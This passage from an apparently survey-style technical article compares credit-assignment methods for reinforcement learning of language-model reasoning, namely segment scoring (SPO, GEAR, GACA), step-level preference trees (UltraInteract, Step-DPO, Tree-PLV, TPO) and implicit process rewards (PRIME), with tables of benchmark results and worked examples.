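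| HRM | 72.2% | 74.4% | 80.0% |

The PRM's accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, probably because a larger pool included more bad steps that it overrated. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had only 90 problems, but the 22-point gap at N = 24 is still unlikely to be due to chance. In other tests, with up to 512 candidates per step, the HRM led by 4.8 points on 500 MATH problems and by 0.8 on GSM8K. Merging steps also creates extra training examples (about 30% more in one of the experiments), so some of the gain may come from them.

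### Where to cut a solution

Line breaks are the simplest boundaries, and VinePPO uses rules of this kind. Other methods split the text at words that signal a change of direction. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) cuts where a new paragraph opens with an expression such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Going back". "But" is a less reliable marker because smaller models often use it as filler.

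The model can also mark the boundaries itself. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) describes a prompt for tagging each self-contained part of the model's reasoning. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar arrangement. It argues that tokens are too fine a unit when rewards are sparse and that boundaries imposed from outside may leave a thought incomplete. Since the model already writes in marked thoughts, it can restart from any boundary without entering an unfamiliar state. However, a policy in training could learn to place its boundaries wherever they earn the most reward.

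Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared four rules directly. Their method trains a model to reason more briefly by rewarding units that raise the probability of the correct answer and putting most of the penalty for excess length on units that don't. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Boundary rule | Accuracy, 500 MATH problems | Average tokens | Accuracy, 2025 AIME | Average tokens |
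|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 79.3% | 1,319 | 21.3% | 4,128 |
| Line breaks | 84.4% | 1,450 | 22.5% | 4,307 |
| Marker words | 85.7% | 1,788 | 23.3% | 5,306 |
| Chunks of about 350 tokens | 86.5% | 1,597 | 23.3% | 4,627 |

Each chunk runs on to the next line break. Single sentences were clearly too short for this method, possibly because it penalized necessary sentences that added little on their own. Chunks much smaller or larger than 350 tokens also did worse. Splitting at marker words came close to the best accuracy but left the answers longer.

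### Segment Policy Optimization

*Segment Policy Optimization* uses the policy's own uncertainty to set the boundaries. The chain version of the method (SPO), meant for short answers, works as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer. Every token to which it gave a probability below 0.9 counts as a cutpoint.
2. SPO divides the answer into segments with equal numbers of cutpoints, five in the main experiment.
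3. Nine rollouts from each boundary give the estimated values, and so the advantage of each segment.
4. The update applies this advantage only to the cutpoints and skips the tokens that were nearly certain.

The cutpoints are placed at low-probability tokens because the value can change only where the answer might have gone differently. In one example, a model had to price 24 maple trees but wrote 600 as the number of trees, and it had given the 6 a low probability. Another line of the same solution contained no uncertain tokens, so cutting at line breaks would have used rollouts at both ends of that line to measure a change close to zero.

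The chain version discards its continuations once it has the values, which is too wasteful for long answers. The tree version trains on them. The policy writes six fixed-length openings for a problem, then six fixed-length continuations of each opening, then six endings for each continuation. This produces 216 complete answers from 258 pieces of text, whereas 216 separate three-part answers would need 648. A piece that ends an answer has a value of 1 or 0, and any other piece has the average value of the pieces that directly follow it. A piece's advantage is its value minus the average for the six pieces that share its starting point. Pieces with an advantage of zero are left out of the update.

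In tests on GSM8K with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the chain version was 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than PPO and GRPO. It reached 56.7%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. Much of that difference doesn't require segments, since restricting GRPO's update to uncertain tokens, as in the last step of the procedure, raised its accuracy to 53.6%. SPO without this restriction scored 55.0%. Segment advantages therefore add 9.3 points to ordinary GRPO but only 3.1 to the restricted version.

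Segments of two cutpoints (uncertain tokens) did slightly better than segments of five, and segments of 100 did much worse. Few grade-school answers are likely to contain more than 100 cutpoints, so the longest segments probably came close to one score per answer. The researchers conclude that token-level advantages would bring little further improvement. They didn't test single tokens, but segments of two cutpoints are nearly that fine. The comparison with PPO is weaker evidence against token-level credit, because PPO's worse results may be due to its value network rather than to scoring each token.

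Splitting at cutpoints also beat splitting at line breaks or at fixed lengths on GSM8K, and it used the fewest rollouts of the three. The tree version still uses fixed-length segments (600 tokens in the experiments on long answers) because a segment that long almost always contains some uncertain tokens. This may also be why fixed chunks worked well for Li, Li and colleagues.

For long answers, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with limits of about 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens and tested it on 500 MATH problems.

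| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO, tree version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO's advantage over GRPO nearly disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish its response. SPO seems mainly to have taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, rather than to solve problems it could not solve before.

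### Units that vary within an answer

SPO applies one rule throughout an answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, score some stretches token by token and others as segments. They compare the policy with a copy of the same model whose prompt also includes the correct solution. Where the policy gives its own token a much higher probability than the informed copy does, a segment begins. It ends when the policy's uncertainty about the next token rises to more than 1.5 times its level at the start. All tokens in the segment receive the divergence score d of its first token, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Tokens outside segments keep their own scores. GEAR then multiplies the GRPO advantage by

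1.1 − 0.2d if the answer is right, and 0.9 + 0.2d if it is wrong.

The adjustment is small. If the informed copy's predictions matched the conversion in the train solution, those tokens would still receive 90% of the usual penalty, while the multiplication might receive 110%.

Even so, the reported gains over GRPO are large. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 73.8% on the main mathematics test and from 43.1% to 50.3% on the 2024 AIME. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 38.3% to 53.7% on a test of multi-step tool use. On the main mathematics test, weighting each token separately gave only 68.3%, and using segments that ran from one tool call to the next gave 68.2%. These results support flexible segments, but accuracy is sensitive to the settings. Doubling the divergence needed to start a segment, from 0.1 to 0.2, reduced it to 69.3%.

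*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which keeps the boundaries fixed and varies the source of the credit. Each turn of an agent has two advantages, one from the outcome of the whole attempt and one from a comparison with turns in other attempts that began from the same observation. GACA combines them as

(1 − λ) · A(attempt) + λ · A(turn), with λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

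where c measures how improbable the agent's response was, relative to the average for that attempt. An average turn has c = 1 and takes 75% of its credit from the local comparison. A response twice as surprising takes all of it from there. The idea is that improbable responses tend to occur where the agent has a real choice. In a check on 64 situations, two fresh responses led to different actions 18% of the time where c was higher and 10% where it was lower.

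On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded 85.9% of the time with credit from whole attempts only and 84.6% with credit from turns only. The best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%, and GACA, which adapts the mixture, reached 96.9%. Most of the gain therefore comes from mixing the two kinds of credit. The further 3.8 points from adapting the mixture are less certain, because the main result rests on a single trained model, evaluated three times. Shuffling GACA's weights among the turns of each attempt reduced success to 88.5%, so it matters which turns get which weights. On WebShop, GACA reached 81.0% with the same size of model, compared with a published 67.4% for GiGPO, an earlier method that combines the two kinds of credit in fixed proportions.

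### What a larger unit can hide

The main objection to scoring larger units is that the score doesn't show which part failed. Scoring steps 1 and 2 of the train solution together would give 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375, which penalizes the correct conversion along with the wrong multiplication.

FaithMed directly tests whether scoring turns separately helps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained one version with the same medical criteria but a single process score for each attempt. Average accuracy was 41.5% for the smaller model and 56.8% for the larger one, within half a point of outcome rewards alone and well below the 47.8% and 61.2% from separate scores. After the preliminary fine-tuning, the single score did slightly worse than outcome rewards for the larger model and 2.2 points worse for the smaller one. The researchers found that an early search received credit or blame for criteria that only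 later turns could meet. Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern when they combined their mathematics rubrics into one score per answer.

By design, the HRM's merged pairs get a positive label when the second step repairs a mistake in the first, so the label doesn't record the mistake. This does little harm when the model is only used to choose a promising next step. In reinforcement learning, however, a positive reward spread over the whole pair would also make the original mistake more likely. Wang, Jiang and colleagues did not use the HRM for reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much this would matter.

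## The case for preference trees

A single score for a merged stretch of reasoning can hide a mistake that a comparison would expose. A preference tree contains many such comparisons, with labels at each fork showing which continuations of the same text are better than others.

Preference labels are easier to produce because the labeller only has to decide which branch is better, not by how much. They also tolerate some measurement error. At step 2 of the train problem, a weak completer's success rates might be 0.5 after dividing and 0.06 after multiplying, when the policy's own rates are 1 and 0.125, but dividing would still be preferred. Failed attempts can also be used for training, each as the worse half of a pair.

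When DPO trains on such pairs, the shared opening does not affect the update. DPO's implicit reward is a log ratio of probabilities, so it is a sum over the answer's tokens. If both answers begin with the same 12-token conversion, those tokens add the same amount to both sums and cancel. The tokens cancel only if the two branches share the opening word for word, so it matters where the tree forks.

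### An UltraInteract tree, turn by turn

The best-known dataset of preference trees doesn't fork at reasoning steps. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built UltraInteract from 12 existing sets of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and looked for problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo fails to solve. The problem is the root of the tree. Every other node is a complete attempt at the problem, usually with several marked steps in text or Python code. A tree for the train problem could grow like this:

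1. One model writes a wrong attempt, the three-step solution that ends in 45. Another writes a correct attempt that ends in 80. The two form the first pair, and the correct attempt ends its branch.
2. The wrong attempt receives feedback. A Python interpreter returns the output of any code and reports that the answer is wrong. GPT-4, which sees the reference answer, explains that speed is distance divided by time.
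3. With this feedback in the prompt, models write a second pair of attempts. One divides 60 by 0.75 and gets 80. The other now converts 45 minutes to 0.45 hours and gets 133.
4. The correct attempt again ends its branch, and the wrong one goes on to a third turn. The tree stops after five turns at most.

The result is a lopsided tree, a chain of wrong attempts with a correct one beside each where the researchers could obtain it. To find a correct attempt, they sampled 20 and picked at random from any that were right. If none were, they repeated this with stronger models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, and finally showed a model the reference solution. The wrong attempts came from four open models. The correct and wrong attempts in a pair therefore often differ in style too, and a policy could learn to prefer the style instead of correctness. Yuan and colleagues discarded code with syntax errors to prevent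 one such shortcut.

UltraInteract contains 85,918 problems and 219,819 pairs, which compare attempts rather than single reasoning steps. The two solutions in the first pair above share only the problem. Both convert the minutes correctly but in different words, so the conversion doesn't cancel exactly. The label "worse" therefore applies to all 36 tokens of the wrong solution.

Many of the trees are also shallow. Nearly half of the pairs (104,475) come from 13,335 problems, mostly in coding, that have a single turn and no feedback. Among the other 72,583 problems, 53% have only one turn and 21% reach a fifth turn. The deeper trees add practice at recovering from a failed attempt after feedback, which is a different skill from avoiding a wrong step.

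### DPO's failure on UltraInteract

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the correct attempts and some general data to make Eurus-7B. They then trained it with three preference methods, DPO, KTO and NCA. The KTO and NCA losses depend on each answer's reward, not only on the difference between two answers' rewards. The training data combined the UltraInteract pairs with about 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general conversation.

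| Test | Before | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode (programming contests) | 20.0 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
| MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Mathematics over five turns with feedback | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| Average of 12 tests | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |

KTO and NCA improved Eurus's scores on average, especially when the model could respond to feedback, but neither improved its LeetCode score. DPO lowered most scores, and it failed completely on the 70-billion-parameter version, where the rewards fell without limit.

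Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit rewards during training. Under KTO and NCA, the rewards for correct attempts rose while the rewards for wrong attempts fell. Under DPO, both fell, but the rewards for wrong attempts fell faster. The DPO loss still improves because it depends only on the gap between the two.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.2 and one wrong answer a probability of 0.1, and training changes these to 0.1 and 0.01. The log ratios are −0.69 and −2.30, so the gap has grown by 1.61 and the loss has fallen. But the correct answer is now half as likely, and the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 0.7 to 0.89. Many of those other answers would be acceptable in conversation, but most are wrong in mathematics, which is why Yuan and colleagues believe reasoning models need training that raises the reward of the correct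 answer itself.

They call this a hypothesis. Their evidence is that the three methods rank in the same order by final reward on correct attempts as by average test score. This is suggestive, but it is only three data points. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work that found DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones, which supports part of the explanation.

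### Forks at the first wrong step

Many researchers have since moved from comparing whole answers to comparing steps, a shift that *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) present the simplest version in *Step-DPO*, where they start from a wrong solution and build one fork at its first wrong step.

One of their problems asks for the smallest positive x such that x + 4609 and 2104 differ by a multiple of 12. The model correctly worked out that x must differ from −2505 by a multiple of 12. In step 4 it added 12 × 210 to −2505 and got 30 instead of 15, so its final answer was 6 instead of 3. People or GPT-4 check the steps in order until they find the first error, here in step 4. The model then writes several new continuations from the end of step 3, and the researchers keep those that end in the known answer. The first step of a kept continuation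 becomes the preferred step. Since a wrong step can still lead to a right answer, people or GPT-4 may check the preferred steps too.

Each pair contains two versions of one step after an identical opening, and training uses the ordinary DPO loss. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 55.0% for DPO on whole answers. For a 72-billion-parameter model, it rose from 61.7% to 64.1%, compared with 62.5% for DPO. The advantage over DPO is in the expected direction but small, and chance could explain it for the smaller model.

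The preferred step has to come from the model being trained. When GPT-4 wrote the corrections instead, the smaller model reached only 55.1%. Lai and colleagues explain that a model gives GPT-4's wording a very low probability, which DPO struggles to raise. UltraInteract's attempts also come from other models, which may be another reason DPO did poorly there.

*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) retested both methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and added its own method. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

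| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Step-DPO gained about a point on three models and lost 0.8 on the fourth. DPO on whole answers collapsed on Qwen2-7B-SFT, although the same model gained 0.2 points from it in Lai and colleagues' experiment. Whole-answer DPO therefore seems unreliable in mathematics but not certain to fail, and step-level pairs at least avoid the collapse.

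Full-Step-DPO, the most accurate method in the table, uses no forks. It samples 32 complete solutions to a problem and pairs high-scoring correct ones with low-scoring wrong ones. A PRM scores every step, and the loss gives more weight to high-scoring steps in the correct solution and low-scoring steps in the wrong one. Xu and colleagues trained this PRM by giving each step the label of its final answer. Their method formed 16 pairs per problem, so some of its lead may come from having more data. Still, the result weakens the claim that paired solutions must share an opening for a model to learn from steps.

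### Trees from search

Step-DPO takes one fork from each failed solution, but a search can produce a fork at every step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Monte Carlo tree search as a common way to do this. The method, also used in the game-playing program AlphaZero, repeatedly moves down the tree from the root, favouring steps that look promising or that it has seldom visited. Each time, it adds new steps at the end and uses the result to update the estimated value of each step along the path.

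Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, combine such a search with DPO. They estimate a step's value by adding a score for the final answer (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) to the probability the model itself assigns to the reasoning so far being correct. At each depth, the sibling with the highest value becomes the preferred step and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected step, so a tree ten steps deep gives ten pairs.

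The labels are noisy, so the loss also uses how often the search visited each step. If it visited the preferred step nine times and the rejected one three times, the pair counts as 75% in favour of the preferred step and 25% in favour of the rejected one. After each round of DPO, the updated model searches again to produce new pairs.

Xie, Goyal and colleagues prove a result that justifies this repetition. A fixed dataset may rarely contain some wrong answer that the current policy often produces. If the policy gives that answer a probability of c, training can bring the loss on the data to zero and still leave the right answer with a probability of at most 1 − c. Sampling from the current policy brings the wrong answer into the comparisons. The same argument supports methods that sample new trees throughout training.

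The search improved a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 75.9% to 80.7% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 32.2% on MATH. The higher figures in the abstract, 81.8% and 34.7%, come from a version that also used reference solutions during the search. Comparing step pairs with whole-answer pairs collected using a similar amount of computing is a better test of the tree. The model trained on whole-answer pairs scored 79.7% on GSM8K and 32.9% on MATH, so step pairs scored 1.0 point higher on GSM8K and 0.7 lower on MATH. Step pairs had a much larger advantage on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (74.8% to 63.1%).

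Poor labels probably explain the weak result on MATH. Without an example answer, the model judged its own mathematical reasoning no better than chance. Reference solutions raised the accuracy of the training signal from 81.2% to 97.9%, and MATH accuracy also rose.

He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, take their values from rollouts instead. Their method, Tree-PLV, trains a verifier that ranks finished solutions and leaves the policy unchanged. It builds its trees by best-first search:

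1. The model proposes several possible next steps.
2. Several rollouts from each of them give its value.
3. The search expands the step with the highest value and repeats the procedure from there.
4. Two siblings form a pair if their values differ by at least 0.375.

In the train problem, the difference in score between dividing (1) and multiplying (0.125) would easily exceed this threshold, while the difference between two phrasings of the same correct step would not. Raising the threshold improved the verifier up to a point, probably because it removed pairs whose order was due to chance. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy fell again because too few comparisons between similar steps remained.

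Tree-PLV then extends the better sibling to a right answer and the worse one to a wrong answer. The loss compares the two solutions at the fork and at every later step. Only the comparison at the fork holds the earlier text fixed. The later ones compare steps on different branches and get their labels from the final outcomes.

He, Shen and colleagues trained a verifier on about 100,000 preference pairs made from 6,000 GSM8K problems. When it chose among 64 Mistral-7B solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 82.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 74.9% for a Math-Shepherd verifier and 67.6% for majority voting. On 500 problems from MATH, which wasn't used in its training, it scored 26.8%, compared with 21.2% for Math-Shepherd and 17.0% for majority voting. Its lead over Math-Shepherd on GSM8K shrank to about a percentage point or less when models specialized in mathematics wrote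 the solutions.

A verifier trained on pairs built around the first error, much as in Step-DPO, reached 72.2% on GSM8K, 10.6 points below Tree-PLV. In another experiment, He, Shen and colleagues applied preference training to whole solutions, steps and tokens. All three versions beat a verifier trained on right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions, and the step version did best. This supports training on comparisons when the model's task is to rank solutions. They didn't use the verifier for reinforcement learning, where a reward has to do more than rank.

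### Ranked lists and the weights in TPO

Training on pairs also discards part of a tree that has many branches. *TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) trains on a ranked list of ten solutions to each problem. Two of them, one correct and one wrong, come from Lai and colleagues' dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model writes the other eight, starting from intermediate points in the correct solution. ChatGPT is shown the correct solution and scores each of the ten from −100 to 100. Although the solutions form a tree, each score covers a whole solution rather than a single step.

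The loss compares every pair in the list as DPO does, but it gives more weight to pairs with very different scores and to pairs far apart in the model's current ranking, especially near the top. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 45.2% to 54.4% for Qwen2-7B, a general model, and from 69.5% to 73.4% for DeepSeekMath-7B, a specialized one. Ordinary DPO reached 50.9% and 71.9%.

Much of that lead comes from using more of the data. When Liao and colleagues used DPO to compare the best solution with each of the other nine, the scores reached 53.3% and 72.7%. The rest of TPO's design therefore adds 1.2 and 0.7 points. Outside mathematics, TPO lowered Qwen2-7B's score on the coding test HumanEval from 75.0% to 65.9%.

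TPO tries to reach the level of steps by weighting them. It matches the steps of two solutions by position, converts each step's text into a vector, and computes the cosine similarity of each matched pair of vectors. The contribution of the pair to the reward gap is then

(1 + cosine similarity) × (difference between the two steps' implicit rewards)

Liao and colleagues intend this weight to focus training on the more discriminative steps, but the formula does the opposite. Identical texts have a similarity of 1 and get a weight of 2, while unrelated texts have a similarity near 0 and get a weight near 1. Suppose two solutions to the train problem phrase the conversion slightly differently, with a similarity of 0.95, and then differ at step 2, with a similarity of 0.6. The conversion gets a weight of 1.95 and the decisive step gets 1.6. The weight doesn't matter for steps in an identical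 shared opening, because their reward difference is zero, but among the steps that differ, the most similar ones get the largest weights. A weight of 1 minus the similarity would favour the distinctive steps.

The weights still helped a little. Removing them lowered scores by 0.43 points for Qwen2-7B and 0.25 for DeepSeekMath-7B, and 20 repeated runs suggest that the difference is real. The weights may help because a larger weight lets two similar steps satisfy the loss with a smaller difference in their actual rewards. In a case study, the weights reduced the gap between two correct solutions with the same meaning. Whatever the cause, the gain isn't evidence that TPO identifies the steps that matter.

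### What a preference pair identifies

These methods differ in where they fork and who supplies the label, but all of them learn from differences between scores. DPO and the usual loss for reward models both rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers continuation a to continuation b is

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the predicted probability unchanged. Scores of 2 and 1 give σ(1) = 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101. If labels compare only siblings, the constant can differ from fork to fork, so the data can determine the differences within a fork but not its overall level. Tree-PLV's later comparisons link the branches of one problem, but a separate constant can still be added for each problem and depth without changing the predictions.

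The problem appears when someone adds up step scores along a path. Suppose option A scores 2 and option B scores 1 at the first fork. The two options after A score 2 and 1, and the two after B score 102 and 101. The best path through A totals 4, and the best path through B totals 103. Subtracting 100 from both options after B changes no preference probability, but it lowers the total for B to 3, so the path through A now ranks higher. Scores from different forks therefore can't simply be summed into a reward.

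Ordinary labels also give little information about how much better one option is than the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a labeller who prefers the better option 73% of the time. In UltraInteract, the correct attempt always wins, so the loss −log σ(gap) keeps falling as the gap grows, and the final gap depends on when training stops and how strongly other terms constrain the model. *CPL* (2024) addresses this with Step-APO, which adds estimated advantages to DPO because the true gaps vary greatly between pairs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces binary preferences with graded scores.

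Supporters of preference trees have a good reply to the problem of levels: an advantage also needs only differences at one point. If Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking step a from prefix s, the advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) · Q(s, a′)

where the sum is the average over the steps that the policy π might take. A constant added to every Q at the fork also raises the average, so it cancels. If the two options at each fork in the example above are equally likely, their centred scores are +0.5 and −0.5, whatever the constant. The best path through A now totals 1 and the best path through B totals 0. If the score differences also match differences in the chance of success, these centred scores are advantages, which can be added along a path.

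*GPO* (2025) gives a formal version of the reply. In its setup, both next steps in a pair come from the reference policy, and their advantages determine the preference. Step-level DPO then has the same optimal policy as an objective that weights each step's log probability by exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage and β is the constant that scales DPO's implicit reward. Adding a constant to every advantage at a fork multiplies all the weights there by the same factor, so the optimal probabilities don't change. The scale of the advantages still matters, so the preferences have to reflect how large an advantage is, which a label that records only the winner doesn't do.

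Recovering an advantage also requires enough siblings, in the proportions the policy would produce. Suppose that after the conversion the policy divides five times in seven and multiplies otherwise, and that dividing succeeds with probability 1 and multiplying with probability 0.125. The average is (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.125) / 7 = 0.75, the value after step 1 in the original example. The advantage of dividing is therefore +0.25 and that of multiplying is −0.625. From one pair, we can recover at most the difference, 0.875. Splitting it evenly would give +0.44 and −0.44, which overstates the credit for dividing and understates the blame for multiplying.

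Few of the trees described here meet these conditions. UltraInteract usually has two attempts per turn, written by other models. Step-DPO keeps one good and one bad step, and Xie, Goyal and colleagues keep only the best and worst steps. Tree-PLV's trees come closest because they hold several siblings with a success rate for each. But those rates already give the advantages, and turning them into pairs discards the size of the advantages. Pairs are most useful where a labeller can compare two steps but cannot reliably measure either.

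A reward model can also fix the level with information from outside the comparison. For UltraInteract pairs, the Eurus reward model minimizes

−log σ(r_c − r_w) − log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_w)

where r_c is the score of the correct attempt and r_w that of the wrong one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is 0.31 for scores of 2 and 1 and for scores of 102 and 101. The other two terms add 1.44 in the first case and about 101 in the second, because they penalize a high score for a wrong attempt. For a gap of 1, they are smallest at +0.5 and −0.5. Zero thus becomes the boundary between right and wrong on every problem, and scores for different problems share a common reference point.

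Removing the extra terms reduced the model's score on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 87.0 to 77.5. RewardBench measures whether a model scores the better of two answers higher, so a change in the absolute level of the scores can't alone explain the drop, and the terms must also have improved the differences between scores. They made little difference in best-of-16 selection on MATH (17.3% with them and 16.9% without). The two terms are an ordinary classification loss, which trains the model on whether each attempt is right or wrong. The absolute level of the scores comes from these outcome labels, which later researchers used without the pairs when they trained on UltraInteract's problems.

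## The case for token rewards learned from final answers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, took their problems from UltraInteract but used none of its trees or pairs. They sampled new answers, checked only whether each final answer was right, and trained what they call an implicit process reward model (implicit PRM), which gives a reward to every token.

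If token rewards learned this way are accurate, they avoid most of the work that the other approaches require. Nobody has to decide where a step begins or whether it is correct, and the method needs no rollouts from the middle of an answer. Reinforcement learning already checks the final answer of every attempt, so the same checks can be used to update the reward model as the policy changes.

### From one score to a score for every token

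The method uses the implicit reward from DPO. For a complete answer y, this is

r(y) = β · log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π_φ is the reward model, π_ref is a reference model (usually the reward model before training) and β is a positive constant. Both are ordinary language models. As in DPO, r(y) is a sum with one term per token, and each term is that token's reward. It is positive if the reward model is more likely than the reference model to write the token at that point.

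Training fits only the total reward, r(y). When each answer is labeled right or wrong, the usual loss is cross-entropy, with σ(r(y)) as the predicted probability that the answer is right.

The argument for using the separate terms rests on an identity. If qₜ is the sum of the rewards up to token t, then

qₜ = β · log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

where E is the average over the complete answers that the reference model might write from that prefix. To prove this, note that exp(r(y)/β) is just π_φ(y)/π_ref(y), which equals the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the continuation z. The prefix ratio is fixed, and the average of the continuation ratio is

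Σ π_ref(z) · π_φ(z) / π_ref(z) = Σ π_φ(z) = 1

The whole average is therefore the prefix ratio, and β times its logarithm is qₜ.

So the running sum is a kind of average of the rewards that the finished answer could receive. It gives extra weight to high rewards, which places it between the ordinary average and the maximum. For a fixed r, it approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. If r is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average corresponds to Math-Shepherd's soft label and the maximum to an ideal hard label. The train solution would then have these scores:

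| Point in the solution | Average | β = 1 | β = 0.05 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1 |
| After step 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 1 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yuan, Li and colleagues argue that a score between the two limits may be more accurate than either, because soft labels are too low when the completer is weak and hard labels are too high. But they set β to 0.05, which in this example puts the score very close to the maximum. The score falls by only 0.09 at the wrong multiplication and by 0.90 at the final answer. The result depends on how far apart the rewards for right and wrong answers are relative to β, and a trained model doesn't have to keep them exactly 1 apart.

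The proof also doesn't depend on right answers or training. The identity holds for any two language models that can write the same texts, even if one is a reward model trained to prefer answers in French. The running sum correctly summarizes the rewards that this model would give to complete answers, but those rewards may have nothing to do with mathematics. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the token rewards are accurate.

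### The implicit PRM experiment

Yuan, Li and colleagues used about 33,000 mathematics problems and sampled eight answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained copies of the model with cross-entropy and the three preference methods that the Eurus researchers had compared (DPO, KTO and NCA). For DPO and NCA, which need pairs, they matched right answers with wrong ones to the same problem.

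They tested the reward models by best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems, using solutions from three models and N set to 4, 16 and 64. Each solution's score was the lowest reward of any of its steps. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine combinations of model and N.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4% |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 49.4% |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4% |
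| Implicit PRM, KTO | 45.7% |
| Math-Shepherd method, same problems and answers | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no reward training | 45.8% |

Three of the four versions beat Math-Shepherd, which needs rollouts from every step. According to the abstract, the method uses less than 1/38 of the training data, but in the experiments this figure refers to computation. Collecting the data and training the model took 38.8 times as many operations for Math-Shepherd as for the cross-entropy version.

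The last row of the table scores each step using the original Llama model's log probabilities, without any reward training, and it matches the KTO version. Meta had already given this model preference training, so it was not an untrained baseline, but the best implicit PRM improved on it by only 4.6 points. The KTO and cross-entropy versions beat majority voting only when the researchers combined them with it, by adding up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer.

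Adding more answers per problem improved the reward model more than adding more problems did. Cross-entropy worked even with one answer per problem, but DPO did poorly with two because, for many problems, both answers were right or both were wrong.

Yuan, Li and colleagues also trained the DPO version further on step labels from their Math-Shepherd model, raising the reward of steps marked good and lowering that of steps marked bad. Averaged over the same nine combinations, accuracy went from 50.4% to 50.1%. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and another training method might have worked better. The labels came from checking the final answers of rollouts, so the experiment doesn't test whether human judgements of steps would have helped.

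### PRIME

Best-of-N selection only requires a reward model to rank finished solutions. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used an implicit PRM to train a policy. Their method, PRIME, begins with three copies of one fine-tuned model, which serve as the policy, the reward model and the reference. Each round of training then works as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each problem, and a program checks them. Problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy drop out.
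2. The reward model and the reference give every token its implicit reward. In the first round all of these are zero, because the two models are identical.
3. The reward model trains on the new answers with cross-entropy, using only the right-or-wrong labels.
4. Each token's advantage is the sum of two parts. One compares the answer's outcome with the average outcome of the other three answers. The other adds up the implicit rewards from that token to the end, after subtracting a baseline that also comes from the other answers.
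5. The policy trains on these advantages with PPO's clipping rule.

Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 28.8% on seven tests of mathematics and coding. After 240 steps of training, PRIME reached 41.0%, compared with 36.9% for the same procedure with outcome rewards only. It also needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same success rate on the training problems. A step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so training was still about twice as fast. The method improved every algorithm they tried it with:

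| Training algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO (compares each answer with the others) | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| REINFORCE (uses the reward without a baseline) | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

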